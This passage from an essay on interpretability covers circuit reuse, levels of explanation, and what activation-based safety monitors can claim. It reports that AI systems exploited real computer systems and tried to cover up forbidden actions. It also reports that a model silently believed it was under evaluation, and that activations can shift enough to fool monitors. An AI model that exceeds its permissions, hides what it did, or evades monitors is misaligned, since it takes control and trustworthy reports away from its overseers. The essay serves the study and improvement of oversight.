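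Whether two models use the same algorithm also depends on how finely we describe the algorithm. The circuits of the larger Pythia models have Duplicate Token heads, but Pythia-160m's does not. Some heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the right name, while their counterparts in Pythia help by lowering the score of the wrong one.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the indirect object circuit again in GPT-2 medium, a larger model than the one Wang and colleagues had studied. This is another case of different components implementing the same algorithm. Hu and colleagues also cite the paper as evidence that algorithms stay consistent across tasks while components change, but its main result is evidence against this, since GPT-2 medium used many of the same heads for a second task.

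In that task, the model reads that there is a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to name the pencil's colour. Of the 32 most important heads for each task, 25 were the same. These shared heads can't be specific to names or indirect objects, so our description of what they do has to become more abstract. Merullo and colleagues suggest that they belong to a more general mechanism for choosing among options in the text.

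GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time. Three heads that steer the model away from the wrong name in the first task were active, but they didn't single out the wrong colours. Merullo and colleagues made these three heads and one other attend to the wrong colours, and accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. The heads that copy the answer also paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect object circuit. The experimenters supplied the information about which colours were wrong, so the result shows how the heads use that information but doesn't show that the model could have produced it.

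*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) sensibly concludes that researchers should not assume that a circuit will carry over to a new setting, or that it won't.

### If the parts can change, do they matter?

Philosophers call a state multiply realisable if different physical arrangements can each give rise to it. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam used this idea against the theory that pain is a particular state of the brain. An octopus can presumably feel pain, although its brain is very different from ours. One can make a similar argument against claims about the parts of a network:

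1. Different heads can carry out the same step of an algorithm, in different models or at different times in one model.
2. The step is therefore not the same thing as any particular head's activity.
3. A good explanation of the step should cover every case in which it occurs.
4. So a claim about a particular head is not a good explanation, and we should make claims only about the algorithm.

The flexibility goes beyond heads. Researchers have shown that a network's activations can change enough to cause errors in monitors that read them, while its behaviour stays the same.

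A pluralist can accept the first two steps and reject the third. Elliott Sober argued in 1999 that a general explanation covers more cases, that a detailed one gives more information about each, and that science has reason to want both. Merullo and colleagues could not have learned which four heads to adjust from the algorithm alone. In Pythia-160m, head 6 in layer 4 copied names after 10 billion tokens of training but no longer did after 40 billion. A claim that this head copies names therefore has to specify the point in training, but that doesn't mean the claim is about the wrong level.

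The argument does count against generalizing from a single part. A detector built around head 6 at 10 billion tokens would have stopped working at 30 billion, even though the model continued to do the task. A developer who plans to keep training a model should base a monitor on something that has stayed stable through similar training, or retest the monitor after each update. The particular heads matter for repairing a fault in one finished model, but the algorithm is a better guide to whether a different model will make the same mistakes.

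He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend that each study say which of Marr's levels its main claim is about. They also argue that the levels constrain each other, so a conflict between them calls for further investigation. Suppose researchers think a model finds the subject and matches the verb to it, but the neurons they thought encoded the subject's number turn out to encode the number of the nearest noun. Either they are wrong about the algorithm, or the model uses other neurons when another noun comes between the subject and the verb.

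### Starting from the top

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) think most interpretability research starts at too low a level. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking every molecule. Neural networks are also complex systems, with countless weak, non-linear connections, so Hendrycks and Hiscott would start with patterns of activity across many neurons. They favour representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. It finds such patterns for characteristics like honesty and then strengthens or suppresses them.

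Their main theoretical argument is that any explanation short enough to be useful must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, whereas people can work with an explanation of perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same.

They also point to past failures. A BERT neuron that seemed to have a clear meaning on one set of sentences responded to quite different sentences in another set. Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

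Williams and colleagues reply that mechanistic interpretability isn't reductionist, because a mechanistic explanation doesn't have to treat lower levels as more important or more real. A pattern across many neurons can be part of a mechanism. Hao and Linzen's plural directions in BERT are such patterns, and editing them changed the verb. By the same standard, representation engineering finds parts of mechanisms whenever its patterns affect what the model does.

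This answers the charge of reductionism but not the complaint about results or the argument about compression. The compression argument is persuasive against the possibility of a complete account of a large model. It is weaker against explanations of particular behaviours, since the settings of four heads accounted for most of GPT-2 medium's mistakes about colours. It also applies to top-down methods, because "the honesty pattern is strong" is a very short description of a very large model and leaves out unusual cases too.

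Hendrycks and Hiscott add that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, and infer that we learn little from individual components. But McGrath and colleagues found that other layers can compensate for a missing one, so the removed layer may have contributed a good deal.

### What a monitor can claim

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team has shifted its focus substantially, to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months and to describing models at different levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December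 2025.

One reason for Anthropic's shift is that newer models write down less of their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what it does write is a less reliable way to find trouble. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have exploited real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led them to do it.

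These reasons are about urgency. They fit the pluralist view that the purpose of the research should influence the choice of level, but they don't show that networks lack a correct decomposition, since a team can set a question aside because the answer would come too late.

According to Lindsey, translating activations into text has proved easier, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that do this in production, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of these tools. It uses two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation h into a written description, and the other turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h.

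Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method found cases in which, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put it, Claude "believed, but did not say" that someone was evaluating it. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes activations as encoding "Claude's thoughts". Both claims are about the whole model, but the method describes a single activation. Barez and colleagues note that methods of this kind neither intervene on the activation nor break it into parts.

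A close reconstruction shows that the text preserves much of the information in the activation, but not that the text means what a human reader takes it to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations. The two copies could in principle end up using a private code in which "the user is a doctor" stands for a formal style of writing. The copy that writes the description is also a capable language model, so, like a powerful probe, it might draw a conclusion that the original model never drew. For example, if an activation records that a prompt mentions "Example Company" and a suspiciously simple password, the copy might write "this is a test".

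Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods. They also report that the descriptions became more informative during training, and that automated investigators equipped with the tool did better at auditing a deliberately misaligned model. This is good evidence that the descriptions are useful. To show that the model *used* what a description reports, an experimenter could change "this is a test" to "this is a real user" in the text, convert both versions back into activations, and add the difference to the original:

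h′ = h + (reconstruction from the edited text − reconstruction from the original text).

If the model then behaves as it does with real users, its behaviour probably depended on the information. The experimenter should compare this result with the effect of an equally large edit for an unrelated change of wording.

A monitor can be useful without any such proof, because its purpose is to find runs that deserve a closer look. But most of its alarms may be false. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 involves misconduct, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of those runs and 1 per cent of the others. In 100,000 runs, it would flag 90 with misconduct and 999 without, so only about 8 per cent of its alarms would be correct. An alarm therefore supports the claim that the run's activations resemble those we associate with misconduct, but not the claim that the model was planning misconduct.

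Saying that Claude *believed* it was in a test requires evidence from more than one activation. The same state should appear when different clues suggest a test, such as a fake company name in one prompt and an implausible deadline in another. Editing that state should change both how the model acts and what it answers when asked whether the situation is real. If only the answers changed, the state would affect the model's reports but not its actions, much as Claude could call a Spanish passage French while continuing to write in Spanish.
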